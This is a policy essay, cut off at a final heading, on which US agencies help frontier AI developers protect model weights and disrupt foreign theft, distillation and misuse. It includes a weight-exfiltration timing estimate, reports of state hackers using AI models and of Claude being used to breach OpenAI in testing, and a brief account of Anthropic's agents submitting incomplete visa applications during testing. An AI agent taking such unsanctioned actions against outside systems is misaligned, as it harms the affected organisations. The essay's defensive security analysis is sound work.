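# Government agencies that help AI developers with security and also disrupt foreign attackers

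## What is being protected, and the two jobs asked of the state

Some state agencies do two jobs that affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The first, defensive assistance, is help to prevent, detect or recover from attacks on a company's own systems, such as a warning about a coming intrusion or a team of testers who try to break in first. The second, disruption, is state action that stops or hinders a foreign attacker, ranging from seizing servers under a court order to military cyber operations abroad. An agency has a dual mandate if it is responsible for defensive assistance and also for foreign intelligence or disruption.

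There is demand for both jobs. In a joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defenses, and imposing consequences on those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models. A government that wants both jobs done can still give them to different agencies.

### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful answers, and the developer stores them as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer.

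In its study of how to secure frontier models, RAND (2024), an American research organization, singled out weights because they combine the results of computing power, data and research. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Both models are old now, but the gap explains why theft is attractive, since a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

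The theft of a model's weights cannot be reversed. The developer has no control over the stolen copy, so it cannot cut off the thief's access, monitor what the thief asks the model or install a fix. The thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release, according to *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting frontier models (Thiergart, 2025). RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

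Size works in the defender's favor. Take a model of one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each:

- Size: 10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2 terabytes.
- Over a link of 1 gigabit per second: 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- Over a link capped at 10 megabits per second: 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice it. If a security team had, for illustration, a 10 percent chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, the thief would finish undetected about 98 percent of the time on the fast link and about 14 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 18.5) on the capped link. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning and finds that compressed weights would transfer much faster, so the times above are upper bounds.

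Output caps are at least conceivable because text needs little bandwidth. Ten megabits per second can carry about 1.25 million characters of plain English a second. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly damage normal service. A network cap also wouldn't stop an insider from copying data to a portable drive, which can easily hold two terabytes.

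### Theft, distillation and misuse

Foreign groups can benefit from an American model without stealing its weights. How much each of the state's two jobs helps depends on what the group is doing.

An intruder or insider can steal weights by copying the files, whereas malicious distillation requires only the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The technique is ordinary, but it becomes malicious when a company collects another company's outputs at scale, against the terms of use, to train a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many such cases and named Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*,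 Reuters, about 1 October 2026). The month before that report, three American agencies issued a joint warning about the practice (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

The remaining threat is that a customer, usually under a false name, uses a model the developer still hosts to hack someone else. A campaign that the security company CrowdStrike described in October 2026 shows how this differs from attackers running their own model. HotAir's *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (2026) quotes an NBC News account that Chinese state-linked hackers attacked more than 200 organizations in 11 days and compromised at least nine. The hackers relied heavily on DeepSeek's model and also used a subscription model that CrowdStrike did not name. China generally denies accusations of hacking.

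The provider of a subscription model can close a user's account. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, explain that hackers like such models because they can run them locally and change the settings. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* contrasts this with leading American companies, which keep their strongest models on services they control, making use easier to restrict. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can also run it locally and change the settings, and the developer cannot cut them off.

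| Threat | What defensive assistance can do | What disruption can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Harden the company's systems, warn it, help it catch the transfer | Hinder the group before or during the theft; afterwards, only make the copy harder to use |
| Malicious distillation | Help the developer recognize and block the accounts involved | Act against the networks of accounts and the companies behind them |
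| Misuse of a hosted model | Pass on identities and methods so that the developer can close accounts | Take down the hackers' servers and tools |

Timing accounts for most of the differences in the table. Distillation and misuse continue for as long as the attacker has access, so the state can limit the harm even by interrupting them late. Theft of weights does its damage once the copy is complete, so stopping it depends mostly on defense, though disruption can still help if an agency knows about the attackers early enough.

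### Security levels, and where developers stand

How much defense a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways an attacker could get model weights, and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
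|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Four |
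| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Eight |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the requirements become much more demanding at the higher levels. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied everywhere, whereas SL5 requires keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

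There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. The most specific estimate comes from Thiergart, who said in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, a few very advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She said this was her own assessment and that nobody states it publicly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scale from weights to research know-how. They write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, which is a guess, not the result of an audit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' security commitments as uneven.

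In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This is only rough evidence about the security of model weights, which a developer may guard very differently from code. But if a commercial firm can reach private code, it would be rash to assume that a determined intelligence service would get no further.

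The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true, but it is less certain. Alper wrote around 1 October 2026 that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, which is a looser claim than "none confirmed". Seven weeks later, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to capabilities extracted from American ones, a kind of extraction that does not require the weights.

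The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have little reason to volunteer the information. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt to reach their weights and for details of their defenses. Presumably even someone in his position did not already have access to this information.

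### Why companies cannot do it alone

To show the scale of state hacking, RAND noted that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that Christopher Wray, then director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. States also reuse their tools, so attacking one more target costs them far less than the first. A company that expects few attacks because a good browser flaw costs $500,000 may overlook intelligence services that already have one.

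Frontier developers also have money and could spend it to narrow some of this gap, but they cannot readily buy classified intelligence or the power to vet people as a state does.

A company sees only the activity that touches its own systems, while a state that gathers signals intelligence, by intercepting communications or entering foreign computer systems, may see the attacker choosing targets and preparing tools. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, and concluded that developers face state threats that exceed what any single company can address. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance, and better sharing of threat information and incident reports second. Sharing information is defensive assistance, but deterrence needs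 a credible way to hurt the attacker, which requires disruption or something close to it. Several of the authors work for companies that would gain from parts of this agenda, as they disclose. Developers would still need classified warnings even if the authors' views were set aside, because a company has no lawful way to spy on a foreign intelligence service.

Vetting is similar. An employer can check references and monitor staff, but it cannot search a government's files for a candidate's contacts with foreign intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vetting to government standards among the measures for their top two levels, and warn that developers may be unable to implement some of those measures without the state's help. Yet the government's existing procedures fit the industry badly. Thiergart said that American security clearances are too slow for AI companies, that many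 of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that the strict compartmentalization usual in secret work would reduce productivity too much.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much these measures would achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case developers need less from the government than the SL5 literature implies. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, defensive assistance will fail in the worst cases however good it is, and disrupting attackers matters more.

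### Competence and trust

The argument for giving one agency both jobs starts with the fact that much of the intelligence a state can usefully offer a developer comes from spying on the attacker. An agency that has been inside a foreign group's servers knows what the group is after and can warn the target, and what the target finds in its own logs can help the agency find the group again. Splitting the jobs between two agencies adds delays and secrecy rules to that exchange.

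The argument for separating the two jobs also starts with what developers share to get help. A developer may have to show an agency its network, its unfixed software flaws and perhaps its models, and an agency that also attacks foreign systems has its own uses for all three. It might withhold a warning to protect a source, or leave a flaw unfixed so that it can exploit the same flaw against others. Even if the agency did neither, the developer could not easily confirm that.

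Whether one agency should do both jobs depends partly on whether it can do both well, or whether the urgent needs of one would keep taking staff, attention and information from the other. It also depends on whether companies trust the agency, because its defensive help relies on what they are willing to reveal. An agency could be excellent at both jobs and still learn of a theft too late because the developer hesitated to report it.

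## The legal powers of the American agencies

American law divides the jobs of helping AI developers with security and disrupting foreign attackers among at least six agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects the country's signals intelligence, has the clearest dual mandate and can contribute a lot to both jobs. Others work almost entirely on one.

| Agency | What it may do for a company | What it may do to a foreign target | Main legal basis |
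|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Share intelligence and give technical help, if the company agrees | Collect signals intelligence | Executive Order 12333; two presidential memoranda of June 2026 |
| Cyber Command | Share threat information | Carry out military cyber operations | Title 10 of the US Code |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn, advise and help with incidents on request | Nothing | Homeland Security Act |
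| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Warn victims and investigate intrusions | Investigate, seize servers with a court's permission, run counterintelligence | Title 28 of the US Code; criminal statutes; Executive Order 12333 |
| Department of Energy | Lend expertise from its laboratories | Collect openly available information and analyze it | Executive Order 12333; a June 2026 memorandum |
| Director of National Intelligence | Arrange partnerships and coordinate other agencies | Set priorities for collection | National Security Act; a June 2026 memorandum |

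### The limit on NSA's protective role

NSA's authority to spy comes mainly from Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in December 1981 and later presidents amended. Under that order, the NSA Director collects signals intelligence, by clandestine means if necessary, and passes it to the rest of the government. NSA may spy on a foreign hacking group that targets AI developers because information about the group counts as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It may break into the group's servers to collect that information, but the order gives it no general power to destroy what it finds there. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also applies to NSA surveillance inside the United States and adds court oversight.

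The same part of the order makes the NSA Director the National Manager for national security systems. On 12 June 2026, Donald Trump restated this role in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* and rescinded the two documents that had defined it, National Security Directive 42 of 1990 and National Security Memorandum 8 of 2022.

NSPM-12 uses the definition of a national security system in title 44 of the US Code. This roughly covers systems that an agency, or someone working on its behalf, uses for intelligence, code-making, military command, weapons, other critical military or intelligence work, or classified information. A frontier developer's training cluster could be important to national security and hold some of the most valuable files in the country, yet still fall outside the definition because the company runs it for itself.

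Within that boundary, the NSA Director, as National Manager, sets cryptographic requirements and assesses how secure systems are. The Director can also issue an emergency directive after learning of a substantial threat or receiving intelligence that an adversary can and intends to attack such systems. The directive goes to the head of the agency concerned and can cover systems that another organization runs for that agency. NSA must tell the agency's chief information officer before examining or monitoring a system.

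Suppose NSA learns that a foreign group plans to steal a model, and the developer keeps copies of the weights in three places:

- **The developer's training cluster:** NSA can warn the developer and offer help, which the developer can decline.
- **The servers that run the public service:** NSA again needs the developer's agreement.
- **A classified network of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense):** The NSA Director can issue an emergency directive to the department, for example to disconnect the system.

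All three copies contain the same weights, so a thief will presumably go for the one that is easiest to steal. NSA's strongest protective power covers the copy on classified networks, which is probably the hardest to steal. Models are already on such networks. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security.

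NSPM-12 allows the National Manager to work with the private sector, but only to carry out the responsibilities set out in the memorandum, which concern national security systems. The role gives NSA staff no right to enter a developer's own network, so they can examine it or help protect it only with the developer's consent.

Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share only certain categories of information about "United States persons", under procedures that the attorney general approves. The term includes companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. One of the permitted categories is information collected with the company's consent. A developer that gives NSA access to its logs therefore gives up some of this protection, so the wording of the agreement matters a great deal.

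NSPM-12 also narrowed the NSA Director's authority over the government's own systems. Under the 2022 memorandum, the director, as National Manager, could issue standing orders called binding operational directives. Trump moved that power to the Committee on National Security Systems, where NSA has one of four seats, but the director can still issue emergency directives. Another clause bars any measure under NSPM-12 from impeding military or intelligence activities. It covers government systems, but a developer might reasonably doubt that its own security would get higher priority.

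### The AI Security Center

NSA works with developers mainly through its AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA Director, announced the center in September 2023, after an agency study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. He placed it inside NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. NSA already used the Collaboration Center to help protect the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The AI Security Center would bring together the agency's AI security activities, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

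Nakasone wanted the center to be NSA's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" in its guidance on AI security, and he presented this link to intelligence collection as a reason to put the center at NSA. But he mostly had in mind systems belonging to the government and its military suppliers. He described the goal as secure AI within "our national security systems and our defense industrial base", with industry as a partner.

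A year later his successor, General Timothy Haugh, described a role closer to what a frontier developer needs. He said NSA could help by protecting intellectual property and by defending models so that people use them properly, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit. NSA now describes the center's goal as defending "the Nation's AI" through intelligence-driven collaboration with industry and others.

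This broader goal came with no new power over companies. The center is a unit of NSA and works within the director's authority, so it can't inspect a developer's network without permission. The center's name may change, because Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

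### Cyber Command, CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy

Cyber Command is a military command with its own legal authority, though its commander also leads NSA. It carries out cyber operations abroad under title 10 of the US Code, on orders from the president and the secretary of war. It has no standing authority to defend a private company's network. It can share threat information, and a civilian agency can ask for its help, but a developer that discovers an intruder would normally contact someone else first.

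CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, most clearly exists to help. Under the Homeland Security Act, it can give private companies technical assistance and help them respond to incidents if they ask. Its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. That limit would also apply to the directive on AI-enabled cyber threats that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was preparing around June 2026, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

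CISA has no authority to spy on or attack anyone abroad. A developer can show it an unfixed flaw without worrying that CISA will use the flaw in an operation, though the developer might still worry about what CISA passes on. But CISA depends on other agencies for secret intelligence about who is planning to attack. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave CISA more work helping governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that the order put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Even purely defensive work is therefore divided between agencies.

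The FBI both helps developers with security and disrupts foreign attackers, and most of its power comes from criminal law. Hacking into a developer's network is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The FBI can investigate both, warn the victim, and seek a warrant to seize servers. Under Executive Order 12333 it also coordinates counterintelligence inside the United States, so it is the natural agency to investigate a developer's employee who is working for a foreign intelligence service.

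The FBI depends less on a developer's consent than NSA does. If a company refuses to invite agents in, prosecutors can obtain a grand jury subpoena for its records or ask a judge for a search warrant. These powers help when an executive would rather hide a theft. Companies may also be more careful about what they volunteer, because information they give the FBI to get help can become evidence.

The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, has since organized this work more tightly. Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026, which the department made public on 5 November. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on the task force. One of its targets is the misuse of AI by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

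The task force will also write guidance on how to assess companies' compliance programs. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, said the department plans to press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. A developer that calls the FBI about a theft might therefore be talking to a department that is also examining the developer's conduct. This conflict differs from NSA's and would exist even if the FBI had no foreign targets.

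The Department of Energy has no comparable investigative powers over AI developers, but its national laboratories have long experience of guarding secret science. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes how the department is to combine the laboratories' data and supercomputers for the Genesis Mission, Trump's program to use AI in scientific research. The department's intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, but under Executive Order 12333 it may collect information only openly. Its experts could help a developer design a secure facility or judge a foreign model, but other agencies would have to do any spying.

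### Two orders in one memorandum

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence community and sets its priorities, while agencies such as NSA collect intelligence. On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the director a role in both protecting AI developers and spying on foreign AI. The instructions are in two paragraphs of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about how military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI.

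Section 4(c) directs the secretary of war, the secretary of energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", but it does not require any company to join. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. They may include services ranging from shared threat intelligence to help with vetting staff.

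The paragraph is unclear about who leads. It calls for the work to go "through the AI Security Center", a phrase that could apply to all four officials or only to the NSA Director, whose title comes just before it. If it applies to all four, the NSA becomes the main point of contact for companies. Agencies must also coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", which suggests Trump expected several of them to approach the same company.

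Section 4(c) leaves out the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. Both can still help companies under their own laws, and Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI Director and the secretary of homeland security, among others. But CISA, which has the clearest defensive job of the American agencies and no foreign targets, has no named role in the partnerships.

Sections 4(f) and 5(e) of NSPM-11 cite the NSA Director's "National Manager authorities" when they assign the director work on data exchanges and security practices inside the government. Section 4(c) doesn't mention those authorities. This omission is consistent with the limit on NSA's protective role, and the drafters probably understood that the authorities don't cover commercial developers.

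Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence, in coordination with the intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The requirement covers everything from chips and data centers to finished models, as well as foreign AI policies and uses of AI. It gives no agency new authority to damage a foreign developer's systems.

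The two paragraphs overlap in staff and subject. NSA has a named role in the partnerships and, as an intelligence agency, will do some of the collecting. If a Chinese company released a model that behaved suspiciously like an American one, intelligence analysts would want to know how the company built it, while NSA's defensive staff would want to help the American developer find the accounts that harvested its outputs. Both groups could use the developer's logs. The developer would probably want to close the accounts at once, but the analysts might prefer to leave them open to see who is behind them.

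NSPM-11 has no public rule for resolving that disagreement. It doesn't name an official to decide it, require anyone to tell the developer, or restrict when defensive staff can pass the logs to colleagues who collect intelligence. Its coordination requirement mainly addresses interference between agencies. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads accountable for civil liberties, but these wouldn't settle whether to leave a distillation account open.

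This omission is defensible because a presidential memorandum usually leaves procedures to the agencies, and existing law still applies, including Executive Order 12333's restrictions on information about American companies. A strict barrier could also block the warnings that section 4(c) is meant to produce.

But "willing" companies must decide whether to take part, and they can predict little from the public text about what will happen to their information. NSPM-11 also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer that wants its logs kept away from intelligence collectors will have to negotiate a separation rule, which keeps the staff, data or decisions of defensive work apart from those of offensive work. Large developers may have the bargaining power to get one, but a small company facing an urgent threat may not.

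Government contracts further complicate consent. Under section 3(b), agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions are possible, including for threat intelligence sharing, but each can last no more than a year and agency heads must report it to two presidential assistants. Agencies may still warn a company that has no contract, but a developer's dispute with the government over how the government may use a model could affect a more formal security partnership.

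### After the deadlines

The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. In August NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said that the agency was talking to developers, whom he didn't name, about getting "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Those talks were about testing and acquiring models, so they are weak evidence that NSA had agreed to protect anyone. In September three agencies issued a joint warning about distillation, which was defensive assistance, but a public warning doesn't require a partnership. Agencies may also have made agreements without announcing them, since neither side has much reason to tell attackers how it defends a particular network.

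NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, or by 3 September. The public text describes the annex's subject only as "sensitive national security issues". The annex might cover collection against foreign AI companies, and it might contain a separation rule. Developers without cleared staff couldn't read such a rule, which would limit how much it could reassure them.

On 4 October, the day after the partnership deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and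 the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reported that they report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four runs NSA, CISA, the FBI or the Department of Energy.

The public accounts mention no new legal powers for the Force. Clayton can coordinate agencies and make recommendations, but he would still have to rely on their existing legal powers to inspect a company or act against a foreign attacker. The Justice Department's task force will be the Force's main contact at the department, which links the Force to criminal investigations as well as to intelligence.

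Clayton has nevertheless described the government as a "cop on the beat". In a broadcast interview on 17 October, he said officials had told Anthropic to help organizations affected by its AI agents and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton's office is also supposed to help protect companies like Anthropic under section 4(c), and Anthropic may find it hard to treat the same office as both a confidential adviser and an enforcer.

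The Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Mandatory reporting could give agencies earlier notice of thefts that companies would rather keep quiet. It would also weaken the protection developers now have in being able to refuse, so it would matter a great deal whether the reports went to CISA, the FBI or an intelligence agency.

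## What security help to a developer consists of

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists six kinds of help that agencies may give to willing AI developers: threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting, joint research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. It describes each in only a few words and doesn't mention what a company must show an agency in return. The best guide to what the help involves and what companies must show is how agencies already help other industries.

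A developer that gets help only with network security could still lose a model to a bribed employee or a tampered chip, even if its network defenses are excellent. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology. The party also buys data from vendors and intercepts data in transit around the world.

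### Threat intelligence

An agency can tell a developer which foreign groups are trying to steal its models and how they work. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threat intelligence:

- **Strategic:** whether foreign states are targeting frontier models, and how hard. Executives can use this to decide how much to spend on security.
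- **Operational:** a group's current campaign and usual methods, which help a security team choose its defenses.
- **Tactical:** technical traces such as internet addresses and malicious files, which a team can search for immediately.

Their study, also published by RAND, drew on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. One industry expert said agencies share too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few of the assessments that executives need. Those assessments depend largely on spying, so the complaint strengthens the case for involving an intelligence agency.

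A company can receive warnings without revealing much, but to get useful ones it has to tell analysts what systems it runs and whether earlier warnings matched anything in its logs.

Threat intelligence doesn't help a company that can't act on it. Interviewees complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant and that having so many agencies to deal with was confusing. Extra warnings can make a company less safe if they cause it to miss an important one. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 15 to 18 percent of security practitioners whose organizations used threat intelligence named a government program as their primary source. They recommend giving developers a single agency to contact, whereas NSPM-11 gives the job to four officials.

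### Red-team exercises

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. In NSPM-11, "joint AI red-team exercises" could mean tests of how a model behaves or tests of the network that holds it. Google and Microsoft have separate teams for the two kinds of test. Only the network tests directly help protect the model's weights.

Developers can hire commercial red teams, but some government teams have access to secret intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers operate. Government teams can also test for longer. CISA's red team once spent eight months assessing a civilian federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. The extra time matters because state hackers may wait patiently inside a network and find weaknesses that a short test can miss.

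Nevo proposes a more ambitious version in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan for reaching the top level of RAND's security scale. He is the lead author of the RAND study that created the scale, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the top level is worth pursuing. Under his proposal, NSA, Cyber Command and the Central Intelligence Agency would lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems. The testers would use zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about), break into buildings and trick employees. They would also start some tests with an employee's credentials, to see whether the defenses could stop an insider.

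A successful test of this kind gives the testers a working route to the developer's weights. All three of Nevo's proposed agencies work against foreign targets, so the developer would have to trust them not to use what they learned for any other purpose. CISA, which doesn't spy on anyone, also offers free red-team tests to private organizations. It is easier to trust, but the other agencies can imitate an attacker more realistically, and the developer's choice depends partly on which of these matters more.

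Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders. The company can watch what the testers do, and both sides can agree in advance on what the testers may touch and who sees the findings. But because the defenders know about the exercise, it can't show whether they would notice a surprise attack. Developers may still hesitate, because visitors could see trade secrets or customers' data, and evidence of poor security might attract regulators.

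The shortage of skilled testers is a more basic problem. Military red teams already struggle to keep staff and meet demand, and government cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's team. Testing five developers every quarter would require five teams working all year if each exercise took three months, or more than 13 if each took eight months, like CISA's (20 exercises × 8/12 of a year). NSA and Cyber Command would presumably have to take some of those people away from foreign operations, or test less often.

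### Staff vetting

A developer's employees can often access its model weights without hacking anything. An agency can check these employees against government records, but the developer must first hand over their names and personal details. A list of people with access to the weights would be useful to a foreign spy, so the agency has to protect it.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to do the vetting:

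- **A full security clearance:** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the employee and keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens are eligible.
- **A tailored background check:** The agency looks for particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, and the company decides what to do about them. This might cover foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority.
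- **A name check:** The company submits names and gets a pass or fail for each one. Chemical plants once had to check staff against a terrorism watchlist, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Its legal authority expired in 2023.

The tailored check seems to suit AI companies best because so many of their researchers are not citizens. NSPM-11 allows agencies to help with vetting but can't by itself provide the missing legal authority.

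A simple pass-or-fail result would be risky for employees. Suppose a company submits 2,000 names, two of which belong to spies. If the check catches half the spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will miss one spy and flag the other, along with about 20 innocent people. A company that sees only "fail" can't tell the spy from the innocent people, and it might remove all 21 from sensitive work. These error rates are invented, but any check for something this rare will produce many false alarms unless it is extremely accurate.

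Vetting also does little to protect against employees who are careless or who start selling secrets because they need money. Employment law limits vetting further. California, for example, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Nevo thinks Congress may need to create exceptions for AI staff and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The clearance agency already had a substantial backlog in 2025, so new exceptions wouldn't necessarily make vetting faster.

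### Joint research

NSPM-11 supports joint research on security problems that companies "cannot undertake alone". IAPS (2025), a think tank, similarly argued to the government that public research can fill gaps that companies overlook, including in model security.

One such gap is protecting weights while a chip is using them. Encryption protects a stored file, but the chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing keeps them in an isolated part of the hardware that other software can't read. Chip makers already sell this technology, but as of 2025, according to Mitch and colleagues, nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and serve a frontier model. They suggest the government could pay for large trials. It could do the same for hardware that limits how fast data leaves a system, since no existing standard covers those limits.

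Leading developers can depend on codebases of up to billions of lines, far too many for people to check by hand. Nevo wants DARPA, the military's research agency, to develop tools that rewrite insecure code automatically, and to expand its work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires. The government could also share more of its anti-tamper technology, which makes hardware harder to interfere with physically. It has withheld some of this technology as sensitive.

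Researchers need to know how a developer's chips and software fit together, but they can often test a protection with a substitute model, so the company doesn't have to share its real weights or give outsiders access to its live network. Most of the work could also go to agencies that don't spy, such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

Joint research takes a long time. Even technical standards can fall behind the industry, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of them, has begun experimenting with quick early drafts. But publishing too early may lock in methods that turn out to be poor. Research could make theft much harder in a few years, but a developer under attack now still needs the other forms of help.

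### Data centers

Better software can't stop some threats to a data center. An intruder might reach the machines, or a supplier might deliver equipment that a foreign service has altered. Electronics also give off faint signals from which a nearby attacker can sometimes recover secrets. A developer can buy guards, cameras and shielded rooms, but it is much less likely to find out which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised.

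Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier models and also defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. He thinks a data center that could do both is unlikely without government support, and proposes building one in stages. Agencies would first study whether this is feasible. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. If the pilots worked, one of the departments would lead construction of full-scale centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centers and operate them in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

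The pilot sites could also store model weights in an emergency. If a developer discovered after training that a model was unexpectedly important to national security, it could move the weights there. But this wouldn't protect the weights during training, and a thief could still take any copy left on the original cluster.

To get this help, a company would have to show agencies its building plans and list of suppliers. In Nevo's full-scale version, it would also keep its most valuable property in a government-owned building, where officials would control entry. Some developers may accept that for a few models, but I expect few would want it for all of them.

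NSPM-11 also called for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security AI facilities. Those facilities are for the government's own work and depend on funding from Congress. They could still give builders experience with designs that private developers might copy.

### Support on the defense-contractor model

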